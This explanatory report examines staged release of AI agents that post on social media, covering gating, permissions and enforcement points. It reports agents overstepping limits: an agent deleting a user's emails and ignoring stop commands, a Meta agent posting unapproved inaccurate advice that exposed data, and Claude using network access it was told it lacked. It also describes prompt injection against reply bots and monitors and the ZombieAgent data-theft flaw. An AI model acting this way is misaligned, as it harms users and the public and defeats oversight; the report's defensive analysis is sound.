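# Staged release of AI agents that post on social media: keeping public replies off until authentication and safety checks pass

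## What it means to release a posting agent in stages

Staged release of a posting agent means releasing an AI agent with its publishing powers off and turning them on in steps, each of which depends on evidence from the step before. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. A chatbot that drafts replies for an employee to copy into a website becomes an agent once it has a tool that publishes those replies. Posting agents use social media accounts to write updates and answer the public, often without a person reading each message first.

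Three parties share control of a posting agent. The developer builds it, the operator runs it under an account, and the platform (X or Mastodon, for example) hosts the account. A power is off by default if it is built into the product but does nothing until someone deliberately enables it. A gate is a stated condition that must be met before anyone enables the power, such as passing a security test or proving that the person giving the agent orders controls the account.

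A hypothetical transport company puts an agent on its public account, where passengers ask 500 questions a day. Most are about delays, fares and lost property. Some are complaints that name a member of staff, and a few come from people testing what they can get the agent to publish.

### From a message to a published answer

A passenger mentions a transport company's account and asks whether the 8.15 to the airport is running. That mention is the trigger, the event that makes the agent act. Chat SDK, a toolkit for building chat agents, handles mentions on X as "post.mention.create" events. The agent's software next gathers context, in this case the earlier messages in the thread, the timetable and live service data. A language model, an AI system that generates text, uses this context to draft an answer. The draft then goes through a check, which may be a word filter, a second AI model or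 an approval step in which a person accepts, edits or rejects it. Finally, the software publishes the text using a credential with write permission, which allows it to publish or change things on the account as well as read them. An operator can also do a dry run, in which the software handles real messages but doesn't publish the replies.

The documentation for elizaOS's *Twitter / X Plugin*, part of a framework for building agents, diagrams separate sequences for original posts and replies. The sequence for original posts includes a review against content policies before publication. The one for replies goes from mention to context to response to publication, and lists no review. The code may well check replies, but an operator could not tell that from the diagram, and outsiders have more influence over the text of replies than over that of original posts.

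Small failure rates also add up along the path. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) points out that an agent often must get many actions in a row right, so rare errors can make the whole task likely to fail. Suppose the trigger, context and draft steps each work 99% of the time and fail independently. All three then work about 97% of the time (0.99³), and roughly 15 of the company's 500 daily questions reach the check with something wrong.

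### Four powers to publish

"The agent can post" may mean any of four things.

| Power | Who starts the exchange | Transport example |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | The agent, addressing nobody in particular | A notice of delays on line 4 |
| Replies to people who mentioned the account | A member of the public | An answer to a passenger who asked the account about a refund |
| Unsolicited replies | The agent, after finding a stranger's post | An apology under a complaint about buses that never mentioned the account |
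| Private messages | Either side | A request for a booking reference |

Both kinds of reply become autonomous replies when the agent publishes them without a person approving the answer.

X sets different rules for these powers. Its *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, let automated accounts publish original posts for information or entertainment with fairly few conditions. These accounts may send automated replies only to people who have asked for contact or clearly signalled that they want it, and may not reply to strangers based on a keyword search alone. Automated private messages need a separate signal, and following the account does not count as one. AI-generated replies need X's written approval in advance. Under X's *Developer Guidelines* for customer support, the transport company may answer a passenger who mentions it but may not approach one who only complained about it in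 public.

The underlying software separates replies from other actions much less clearly. On Mastodon, a single posting command covers original posts, replies and direct messages. Adding the identifier of someone else's post makes the text a reply, and setting the visibility to "direct" makes it a direct message. Sample code from elizaOS also uses one function for original posts and replies. On X, the same write permission covers creating and deleting posts, according to X's *v2 authentication mapping*, so a company that withholds it to prevent bad replies also prevents the agent from deleting them.

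Products then bundle these powers again for convenience. The package in elizaOS's *Developer Guide* combines posting, timeline monitoring, interaction handling and direct messaging. An operator who installs such a package to post service notices may also get a reply bot, unless the developer has provided separate switches. Separate switches are feasible, since another elizaOS sample configures a bot to answer mentions with autonomous original posting turned off.

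### The particular risk of a public reply

The transport agent announces delays using the company's own service data, but when it answers questions it works from text that anyone can send. Microsoft's Tay, a Twitter bot that based its replies on its interactions with users, is the standard example. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) recounts that internet trolls deliberately fed Tay offensive phrases, Tay began to publish offensive tweets, and Microsoft removed it and apologised.

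This can also happen to an agent that, unlike Tay, doesn't learn from its users. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text the agent reads, and the agent follows them. For example, a question about the airport train could include an instruction to announce that the line has closed. Shavit and colleagues warn that a malicious message that hijacks an agent can also hijack an AI monitor that reads it, so the check may not help.

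A reply may be about someone who is not part of the conversation. Suppose a passenger posts that a driver, identified by name, was drunk on route 12. If the agent replies that the company is sorry its driver was drunk, the company itself has now repeated an unproven allegation. Deleting the reply does not reliably undo the harm. X gives other developers who hold copies of a post 24 hours to remove them after the post is deleted, so a copy can remain for a day even if every developer complies, and the rule does not cover screenshots. A serious failure is therefore a published message whose harm deletion would not undo, such as a defamatory claim or a leaked secret.

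Speed makes the problem worse. A clerk who misunderstands the refund policy misinforms the passengers on one shift, but an agent with the same misunderstanding gives the wrong answer to everyone who asks, at any hour, within seconds. Shavit and colleagues discuss a related danger, which they call correlated failures. In their example, a company employs a few people to handle the 1% of loan applications on which its chatbots fail, and then all the chatbots fail at once. Similarly, the transport company's staff might be able to handle five bad answers a day, or 1% of 500, but not all 500.

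Even so, human approval of every reply is not an obvious choice. At two minutes each, 500 approvals take nearly 17 hours of staff time a day, and passengers asking about the next train need an answer before it leaves. Shavit and colleagues add that people who must quickly approve many decisions lose the ability to consider each one, so approval can become a formality. Staged release is attractive because an operator can require approval at first and stop if the evidence supports it.

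### Roots in software engineering

Programmers were releasing features switched off long before AI agents existed. They use feature flags, settings that determine which of two paths through a program runs. In *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, Hodgson (2017) describes a team that puts a new algorithm into a live product behind a flag, then turns it on for the team's own members, then for a random 1% of users, and finally for everybody. Some flags stay in place for years as kill switches that let operators disable a feature when the system is under strain. Hodgson stresses that these must work extremely quickly, without a new release of the software.

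The release to 1% of users is a canary release, named after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, along with its evaluation. Test environments never quite match the real one, so some defects will reach users, and releasing to a small share of users first limits how many are affected. In Google's example, a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic produces an overall error rate of 1%.

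CloudKitchens reports that it puts more than 80% of its service releases through a canary, and that canaries blocked over 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025.

For the transport company, a 5% canary would mean letting the agent answer 25 questions a day while staff handle the other 475. But two features of Google's example do not apply here. Google treats damage as proportional to the traffic exposed, which suits failed page loads, but a single defamatory reply among those 25 can be a serious failure. The example also relies on errors that a server records automatically. The server would log a false statement about a driver as a success, so someone has to read the replies to find it.

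### Roots in AI release policy

AI developers began staging releases for a different reason, which was that they worried about what other people would do with their models. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but at first published only the smallest of its four versions. That version had 124 million parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Larger versions wrote more reliably, and OpenAI feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive content on social media.

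During those nine months, Solaiman and colleagues write, OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse and arranged for four research institutions to study the model. OpenAI found people discussing misuse but minimal evidence of actual misuse, which contributed to its confidence in publishing the larger versions. The team acknowledged that this monitoring could miss well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored actors. Delaying release also had limits, because students at two universities independently replicated GPT-2, and one group published its version. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report, interprets the staged release as an attempt to allow time for testing and for society to adapt. It also proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors can report unflattering findings without fear of losing access.

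Irene Solaiman, lead author on the GPT-2 report, later wrote *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which orders six levels of access from least to most open: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's own servers, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More openness allows more outside research but leaves the developer with less control. Staging can also fail. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the model's weights (its parameters) for download, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

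Shavit and colleagues moved the discussion from models to agents. They measure how "agentic" a system is by how well it adapts and pursues complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. Several of their seven practices amount to controls on an agent's individual powers. The deployer can block some actions entirely and require approval for others. The agent should default to the least disruptive action that achieves its goal, and the user should be able to halt one category of action without shutting down the rest. They offer the practices as building blocks for later standards and leave open how to determine which actions need approval. They also note that none of the seven covers protecting an agent from hijacking by attackers, which is a large omission for an agent that reads strangers' posts.

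### From access to powers, without a common standard

OpenAI chose which version of GPT-2 outsiders could download but had little control over what they connected it to. People soon built and shared interfaces that ran it as a bot on Reddit and Discord. A posting agent's underlying model may already be available to anyone, and the developer or operator instead stages the agent's connection to the social media account.

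*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) uses one scale for what an agent is technically able to do and another for what an organisation allows it to do. The organisation picks a permission level no higher than the agent's ability, and can raise or lower it later without reassessing that ability. The transport company could require approval for every reply in March and for none in June, with the same agent throughout. It could also reverse that choice in July, whereas OpenAI could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. However, the replies from June would remain in circulation. The paper classes a change to stored code as reversible and a command to a chemical plant as irreversible. A public reply seems reversible because it can be deleted, but in the worst cases its effects cannot be undone.

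No single standard defines how to stage such powers. Solaiman noted in 2023 that AI release had no standards body and that staged releases had no standard time frame. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names "validated deployment" as a principle for agents, meaning that release criteria should match the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its setting and the scope of its capabilities. It also finds fewer established technical practices for testing and deploying agents than for other stages of their life cycle.

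The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on parts of the problem. It started its programme on agent standards in February, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In October it published ten principles for agent identity. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not yet fully meet them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The same month, NIST and two other agencies published a voluntary list of incident practices. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the list is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents.

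Frameworks for agent autonomy use the same words differently. In *CAGE-1* (2026), which has five levels of readiness, a "supervised" agent prepares actions and waits for a person to approve them. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), which has four stages, "supervised autonomy" means the agent carries out limited tasks independently, under human review and with rules for escalating problems. Under the second framework, the transport company could truthfully call its agent supervised even if the agent published replies before any employee had read them.

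## What developers have held back at launch, and how they enabled it later

There is no common standard for what to leave out of a first release, so developers decide for themselves. OpenAI, xAI and Amazon have each launched agents with some powers missing or switched off, for different reasons and on different conditions. None of the three announced in these launches that public replies would stay off until authentication and safety checks had passed. The closest precedents involve memory, network access and permission to change things in other companies' software.

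### ChatGPT agent and its missing memory

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It could browse websites, fill in forms, run code and read a user's email and files through connectors to other services. For every user, OpenAI turned off the agent's access to ChatGPT's memory, which stores details from earlier conversations. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document OpenAI published with the launch, attributes this to the risk that prompt injection would leak those memories.

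OpenAI's own tests support the decision. ChatGPT agent did worst in a test where planted text tried to make it fetch sensitive information and send it out. It resisted in 67% of cases, compared with 75% for the better version of Operator, OpenAI's previous browser agent. It did better than Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages, by 95% to 89%. These figures are for the model without OpenAI's monitors and filters, so the finished product was presumably safer. Still, it is risky to keep private information in a model that fails a third of such tests.

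OpenAI also restricted the agent's terminal, where it runs commands. The terminal could fetch images and certain datasets from the internet but could not send other kinds of request. When the agent was using a sensitive site, such as an email or bank account, a "watch mode" paused its work if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

OpenAI also trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions such as buying something or sending an email. In tests, it asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in 99.9% of cases involving "high-stakes communications". OpenAI does not say whether a social media reply would count as a high-stakes communication. If the transport company's agent had to ask before each of its 500 daily replies, 45 would go out unapproved every day at the 91% rate, compared with one every two days at the 99.9% rate.

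OpenAI's only statement on the conditions for restoring memory was that it "may revisit this in the future". It added that the decision on watch mode would depend on its other safeguards and on what it learned from deployment. It gave no test score or date for either.

The later history is hard to follow. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025) release notes list the agent's release to Enterprise and Edu customers on 8 August 2025 but have no entry on memory. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page, the whole agent was off in Enterprise workspaces until the workspace owner enabled it. In October, OpenAI offered an agent mode in its web browser, Atlas. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the rules at the time, which barred agent mode from reading or writing ChatGPT memories.

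OpenAI's later guide, *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, says agent mode can use "browser memories" of sites the user has visited, if the user has enabled them. The guide's list of restrictions no longer includes ChatGPT memories, but OpenAI may have lifted the ban or just shortened the list. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs users to a successor, ChatGPT Work. *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's general guide to memory, mentions no exception for agents. The restriction seems to have lapsed, but OpenAI's notes and guides do not explain when, or what evidence persuaded the company.

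### Grok Bot and its connection to X

Grok Bot comes closer to being a posting agent. Its developer is xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026 and which now publishes as SpaceXSI. Each user's bots share a cloud computer with a browser and stay signed in to the user's accounts. They use connectors where these exist and operate other websites directly, according to *Introducing Grok Bot*, the launch notice from Cursor, the coding company through which some subscribers got access. Cursor presents this as an advantage because work ends up in the real tool, "not a draft you have to move". Engadget's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot is in early beta* lists responding on social media as something a bot can do.

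xAI widened access quickly. It launched the early beta on 11 August 2026 for people on three expensive plans, added cheaper plans on 26 August and opened the product to enterprises on 3 September, as the announcements by SpaceXSI (2026) show. At launch the company already sold other Grok products with enterprise controls such as audit tools and role-based access. However, eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* noted that the launch materials did not specify which of these applied to the beta.

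Whether xAI's bot can publish without approval depends largely on how the user sets it up. On launch day, xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* advised users to state explicit boundaries for publishing content and other actions. The 23 November version describes Auto Review, a feature that is on by default and uses an AI model to decide whether each action runs or waits for the user's approval. Most actions run without approval. A user who wants to approve every post can write an "Ask first" rule, which always stops matching actions. Without one, Auto Review may let a post through. If it stops the post, the approval card may offer "Always allow", which saves a rule that lets similar actions run without asking. A user could therefore give the bot standing permission to publish after seeing only one acceptable draft.

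In the same guide, xAI advises users to start with read-only tasks and drafts, and to require approval before publishing. This is much closer to a staged release, but users have to put it into practice themselves.

xAI handles email more strictly. When a bot writes from its own address because of an incoming message or a scheduled routine, the email waits as a draft until the user presses Send. An email that the user asked for in chat can go out once Auto Review allows it. A reply bot needs much the same distinction, because it would hold back messages that outsiders trigger without blocking the ones the operator requested. The guide describes no equivalent for public replies. xAI also warns administrators that Auto Review does not check every side effect, and that they should combine it with controls that do not rely on a model's judgment.

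On 29 August xAI connected Grok Bot to X. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website* (2026), a log of changes to the company's site, lists four uses for the connection: searching posts, reading the user's timeline, checking mentions and summarising what is happening on X. Paid users also received free credits for X's API. Hutchinson (2026), in *X offers free API credits for its Grok Bot*, described the tool as a way to gain insights into an account's performance. Ramonov (2026) pointed out that the listed functions only read from X and cannot publish to it. Ramonov was writing on the blog of a vendor, Blotato, and had a commercial reason to stress this limit, but the list supports the point.

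As of 14 October, xAI had not announced that the connection can post, or what would have to happen before users could enable posting, so it is unclear whether posting is off by default. Reading before posting would be a sensible first stage, but xAI has not described it as one.

The missing function may also restrict the bot less than it appears to, because a bot with a browser and a saved login could plausibly post through X's website. An operator who wanted a read-only agent would have to choose a read-only connector and also keep X logins off the shared computer.

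### Leaving the decision to an administrator

Amazon Quick, a workplace AI service, has a control called "Deny by Default". When customers apply it to AI features, each new AI capability stays off until an administrator explicitly allows it, according to *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick* by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. This includes capabilities Amazon has not yet developed, which is useful because an agent can gain powers after a customer has reviewed it. The transport company might approve a complaint-summarising tool in March, then find in May that an update lets it answer complaints too.

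Deny by Default is an optional setting that requires an Enterprise subscription, and an account administrator can reverse it. AWS recommends logging changes to these permissions so that someone can detect a reversal.

The control determines only whether a capability is available. AWS describes four later points at which a person can intervene: when someone builds an app, when someone shares a workflow, while a workflow is running, and before individual actions in the desktop version. Approval during a run is optional, and without it, automated workflows run with nobody present. AWS therefore advises customers to focus on reviewing what an automation can access and do before they approve it.

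AWS also gives a reason to enable reading and acting separately. Planted text is dangerous when an assistant can both read content from outside the organisation's control and take a consequential action, so restricting either one reduces the risk. A transport agent that reads mentions and drafts answers for staff does only the first until it can publish the answers itself.

OpenAI let ChatGPT search Slack, a workplace messaging service, before letting it take actions there. On 19 June 2026, it let Enterprise and Edu workspaces add actions such as joining a channel, uploading a file and changing the user's profile, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise at Edu* (2026). Administrators choose which actions to allow, and some actions need wider permissions from Slack. Administrators can therefore control reading and writing separately, but enabling an action may require changing the credential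 as well as the setting.

### Published conditions and beta labels

Engadget explains Grok Bot's beta label as a sign that its features and reliability may change as the company expands the product and gathers feedback. That warning is useful to a buyer, but it does not identify which capabilities are still on trial or what result would end the trial. A release gate makes both clear, at least if the developer publishes the condition for passing it.

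Labels can also differ for nominally the same tool. Claude in Chrome, which lets Anthropic's AI model Claude act in a web browser, is now available on all paid plans. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes it as generally available within two other Anthropic products, Claude Cowork and Claude Code, but still in beta in the Chrome browser. Users in the browser extension or the desktop app choose between three permission modes, and the chosen mode is a better guide than either label to what Claude can do unsupervised. In the manual mode, Claude pauses for approval before every action.

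Developers may also widen the audience for an agent while keeping an approval step. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended Dots, its proactive assistant, to Plus subscribers in supported regions and Pro subscribers in Europe (Releasebot, *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). Dots can sign in to supported websites, but only with approval. Similarly, a developer could let a posting agent answer more passengers while staff still approve each answer.

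The conditions that developers attached to the powers they held back vary in how much they commit anyone to.

| Launch | What was missing or off | For whom | Stated condition for enabling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Memory | All users | None; OpenAI "may revisit" |
| ChatGPT agent for Enterprise, August 2025 | The whole agent | Enterprise workspaces | The workspace owner enables it |
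| Slack actions in ChatGPT, June 2026 | Actions beyond search | Enterprise and Edu workspaces | An administrator enables them; some need wider permissions |
| Grok Bot's X connection, August 2026 | Posting, absent from the listed functions | Connected users | None |
| Amazon Quick | New AI capabilities | Customers who choose Deny by Default | An administrator allows each one |

The administrators' gates specify who decides, but they don't require any evidence, so an administrator could enable a capability without testing it. OpenAI published a reason and test results for its decision about memory, but it didn't say what result would change that decision.

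OpenAI does define a threshold elsewhere in the same system card. It classes a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it activates a set of safeguards for models in that class. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent met the definition but activated the safeguards as a precaution. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model meets this definition, but they would be applying the same criterion.

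A developer can publish the security conditions for enabling a feature without revealing how its tests work. OpenAI withheld the details of its prompt injection tests to avoid helping attackers, but it could still have promised to reconsider memory once the agent resisted, say, 95% of attempts to steal data.

### How much developers disclose

OpenAI is unusual in publishing enough for this kind of criticism. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It recorded autonomy on a scale from level 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to level 5, where the agent works alone while the user observes.

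Chat assistants mostly operated at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. On enterprise platforms, people design a workflow with the AI at level 1 or 2, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5. On six of the 30 products, an event such as a new email could trigger the agent to carry out a task without human involvement. A bot that replies to mentions works the same way. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, require approval for actions by default, but can run in the background without it when triggered automatically.

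Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and 23 had no information on third-party testing. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A report on the underlying model is a weak substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

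Safety information was missing most often for the agents that act most freely. It was missing for 66% of the safety items on enterprise agents and 60% on browser agents, compared with 44% on chat assistants. Perplexity's browser agent Comet, which operates at levels 4 to 5, does not ask for approval once a user has started it. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no third-party testing, and security researchers reported several prompt injection flaws in it during 2025.

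These counts measure only what developers disclosed, because Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and correspondence and did not test the agents. A developer with a blank entry may have tested thoroughly in private. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The index also excludes agents built for a single field and frameworks that require software engineering, so it probably omits much of the software behind dedicated reply bots. Even so, a company choosing an agent could often learn that an approval step exists, but rarely how often it fails.

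### Learning from early use, or waiting

A serious argument for releasing early is that some attacks will come to light only when many people use a product in ways the developer did not foresee. OpenAI had several cybersecurity organisations attack ChatGPT agent before launch, but it still expected to learn more from deployment and built monitors that it could update rapidly as new attacks appeared. Likewise, no tester will think of everything that 500 passengers a day ask the transport company. While the company waits, those passengers also get slower answers.

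Researchers at the security firm Radware found a flaw, called ZombieAgent, that let attackers use ChatGPT's memory and connectors to steal data without the user clicking on anything. OpenAI fixed it in December 2025, according to the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026). Five months earlier, OpenAI had kept memory out of ChatGPT agent for fear of a similar attack, and the discovery suggests that it was right to. (The OECD's entry also reports that data theft had already occurred, but the summary is AI-generated, so that claim needs firmer support.) Advocates of early release can also cite this episode, because Radware could examine those features only after OpenAI had made them available.

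The disagreement is partly about who bears the risk while developers learn from an agent's mistakes. A user who connects an inbox to an experimental agent accepts some risk, if not always knowingly, but a driver whom the agent wrongly calls drunk never accepted any and gains nothing from the improvements that follow. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for public replies than for most features of a personal assistant.

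It also matters whether the developer or operator could learn the same things without letting the agent reply publicly on its own. In a two-week dry run, the transport company would collect about 7,000 draft answers to real questions and could find many of the agent's errors without publishing any of them. Unpublished drafts cannot show how the public will react, and people may start baiting the agent once they see it answer, as they did with Tay. Having staff approve each reply before it is posted would provide some of that evidence, because the approved replies are public. Staff could check 50 replies a day in under two hours.

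## How the switch works and where it must be enforced

A dry run protects the public only if the agent cannot publish, and that depends on where the operator puts the switch. It can go in an instruction to the model, the list of tools the model may use, a separate process that checks outgoing actions, or the credential that the platform accepts. The transport company would see a difference between these options only when the model makes a mistake or follows instructions planted by a stranger.

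### Four places for the switch

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, sorts defences into layers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The layers are the model, the guardrails and architecture around it, the harness (the software that runs the model and carries out its requests) and the tools. A switch is generally harder for the model to defeat the further it is from the model.

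A well-trained model will usually follow an instruction such as "draft replies but never publish them", but if the model errs or a planted message overrides the instruction, nothing else stops the post. Particle News' *Meta confirms Sev 1 incident* reports that Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to seek confirmation. The agent deleted her emails anyway and ignored her commands to stop, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

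Telling an agent that it cannot reach something does not block its access either. The Cloud Security Alliance describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's model Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. A configuration error had left the machines online, and Claude used the connection.

Removing a tool is a stronger measure. The harness carries out only requests for tools it recognises, so a request for a missing reply tool fails whether the model made it by mistake or under a stranger's influence. But another tool may do the same job. On Mastodon, for example, a general posting tool can also reply, and a tool that runs code can do even more. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explains that Meta's personal agent Muse can write its own connectors to services that have a programming interface. An agent like that can reply without a reply tool if it can reach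 a credential with write permission.

A separate process can inspect each outgoing request and tell replies from original posts. It keeps working when the model is confused or hijacked, as long as the agent can't edit its rules, shut it down or bypass it. If the process uses a second AI model to judge the text, the text may fool that model too, as Shavit and colleagues warned. A plain rule that blocks every reply to someone else's post avoids this problem.

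If an agent has a read-only credential, the platform itself rejects any attempt to post. The notes for one version of the elizaOS X plugin list this as a common fault, with posts failing with a 403 error when the credential lacks "Read and write" permission. The block works regardless of what the model wrote or what bugs the harness has. Anthropic makes a related point about the sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent runs. If a credential never enters the sandbox, no user, inventive model or attacker can steal it from there.

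However, X covers posting and replying with a single write permission, so a read-only credential suits a dry run but can't allow service notices while blocking replies. To allow only the notices, the transport company needs the separate process, which should hold the write credential so that the agent never has it.

An access token issued before a permission change may also keep its old permissions. According to elizaOS, operators need to generate new tokens after changing an app's permissions because existing ones don't pick up the change. An operator who switches an app from write to read-only access should therefore revoke the old token and confirm that it no longer works.

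### elizaOS, setting by setting

The X plugin for elizaOS has separate switches for several capabilities, but they are in the same program that publishes the posts. Their names and defaults also differ across three pages of documentation.

| Power | elizaOS developer guide | elizaOS package notes | elizaOS page for `plugin-x` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | `TWITTER_POST_ENABLE`, off | `TWITTER_ENABLE_POST`, off | `postEnable`, on |
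| Answers to mentions | `TWITTER_AUTO_RESPOND_MENTIONS`, on | No switch listed | `autoRespondMentions`, on |
| Answers to replies | `TWITTER_AUTO_RESPOND_REPLIES`, on | No switch listed | No switch listed |
| Search or timeline monitoring | `TWITTER_SEARCH_ENABLE`, on | No switch listed | `searchEnable`, off |
| Dry run | `TWITTER_DRY_RUN`, off | `TWITTER_DRY_RUN`, off | `dryRun`, off |

In the first two pages, original posts are off by default, and the names of the setting that controls them differ only in word order. An operator who copies the name from the wrong page has probably set nothing, so the default applies. With `plugin-x`, the agent would then publish a post every 90 to 180 minutes.

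Automatic replies to mentions are on by default, according to both pages that list the setting. An operator who reads that autonomous posting is off, then supplies a credential with write permission, may therefore start a live reply bot. According to the developer guide, the bot is limited to 10 interactions per cycle, with 15 to 30 minutes between cycles. That is 480 to 960 interactions a day, roughly enough to answer all 500 of the transport company's daily questions.

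**Search.** In the developer guide, this setting controls timeline monitoring. The guide's sample code reads the account's home timeline, selects posts and replies to them. X restricts automated replies to people who haven't mentioned the account, and the writers of these posts may not have done so. The component that monitors the timeline won't start if search is off, so this switch may disable more than its name implies. On the `plugin-x` page, the similar setting controls keyword search instead.

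**Dry run** is off on all three pages. In the sample code, the program checks the setting before a post joins a queue, where it may wait for X's rate limit to reset. A post already in the queue when the operator turns on dry run would still go out. The sample's reply component calls its own function, and the guide doesn't show whether that function checks for dry run. An operator can find out by turning on dry run, mentioning the agent from a second account, and seeing whether it replies.

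The developer guide has another switch for "action processing", which is off by default. A comment beside it mentions likes and reposts, but the sample code also covers quote posts, in which the agent would add its own words to a stranger's post. An operator should treat quote posts as public replies.

The sample code also shows why an instruction or a shorter tool list might not stop public replies. The program posts whatever text the model returns, without a request from the model to publish it. If told not to answer the public, the model might write "I'm not allowed to reply to this", and the program would publish that. Removing the `REPLY_TO_TWEET` action from the model's tools wouldn't interrupt this loop either.

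The code can also misread the switch. The guide's examples store the value "true" as text, and the sample code checks only whether JavaScript treats the value as true. JavaScript treats any non-empty text as true, even "false". The switch therefore depends on the framework to convert the text correctly, and a typo such as "flase" could turn posting on.

Operators should check the documentation for the exact version installed. Even within the `plugin-x` page, one paragraph has the plugin installing itself when it detects credentials, while another requires the operator to install it first. For a dry run, a read-only credential makes most of these uncertainties harmless.

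### The Meta agent that answered without approval

In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question from a company forum. According to The Decoder, which cites reporting by The Information, the agent then posted an answer on the forum without authorisation. A second employee followed its advice, and for nearly two hours unauthorised employees could reach sensitive company and user data. Meta classified the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, and said nobody had misused user data.

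The advice was inaccurate, according to Particle News' *Meta confirms Sev 1 security incident tied to internal AI agent*. Meta's spokesperson pointed out that the agent had made no technical change itself and that a human had changed the configuration. That offers little reassurance to anyone running a reply bot, because public answers cause harm mainly through the people who believe them, such as a passenger who misses the last train after acting on a wrong answer.

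To analyse the question, the agent only had to read the forum and write to the engineer. But it also posted its answer to the forum, where it reached a different audience, without the engineer approving the text. A safer design would have returned the draft to the engineer and left publication to a separate component that acted only after approval. Meta could have enforced this by leaving out the forum-posting tool, checking outgoing actions, or giving the agent read-only access to the forum.

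An approval step alone might not have prevented the exposure, since the engineer might have approved the bad advice anyway and an internal report also cited other contributing issues. It would at least have given someone a reason to read the answer before a colleague acted on it. The post was labeled as AI-generated, but the second employee still followed its advice.

### Muse and the process that guards it

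Meta launched Muse to US consumers on 8 September 2026, with a separate process called Sentinel between the agent and the internet. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters the company had delayed the launch in April to make Muse more secure, according to Arab News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in US with app integration*.

Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, writes that the design assumes the agent may be under attack. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud. Meta divides this machine into two isolated areas, and the agent handles untrusted text in one of them. Even full administrator rights in that area don't extend to the rest of the machine. The real credentials and the security services, including Sentinel, are outside that area.

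When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorises it and, if none does, requests the user's approval, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Sentinel can also block an action outright. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that users can grant read and write access separately, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta (2026) lists sending an email and making a purchase among the actions that need the user's approval.

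A similar process could let the transport agent publish service notices, hold its replies for staff to review and block private messages. But a policy that allows replies would also allow false ones, because it covers the kind of action and not the accuracy of the text. Muse has another service that does some of the work of checking text, using models and classifiers to inspect its main model's inputs and outputs, partly to catch prompt injection.

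In Meta's description, Sentinel itself prompts the user for permission. This matters because the model is the part an attacker is most likely to control. If the model wrote the approval request, it could describe an accusation against a driver as a timetable correction. If it also relayed the answer, it could report an approval that nobody gave. A separate process can show the exact text and recipient from the pending action and record the decision where the model can't change it.

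Arab News differs in saying that the monitoring agent "prompts Muse to seek authorization" in certain cases. The two descriptions match if Muse's app only displays Sentinel's request, but the protection is considerably weaker if the model writes the request. Either way, Sentinel requests approval only for some actions, because Meta's executives worried that people who face constant requests approve them by reflex.

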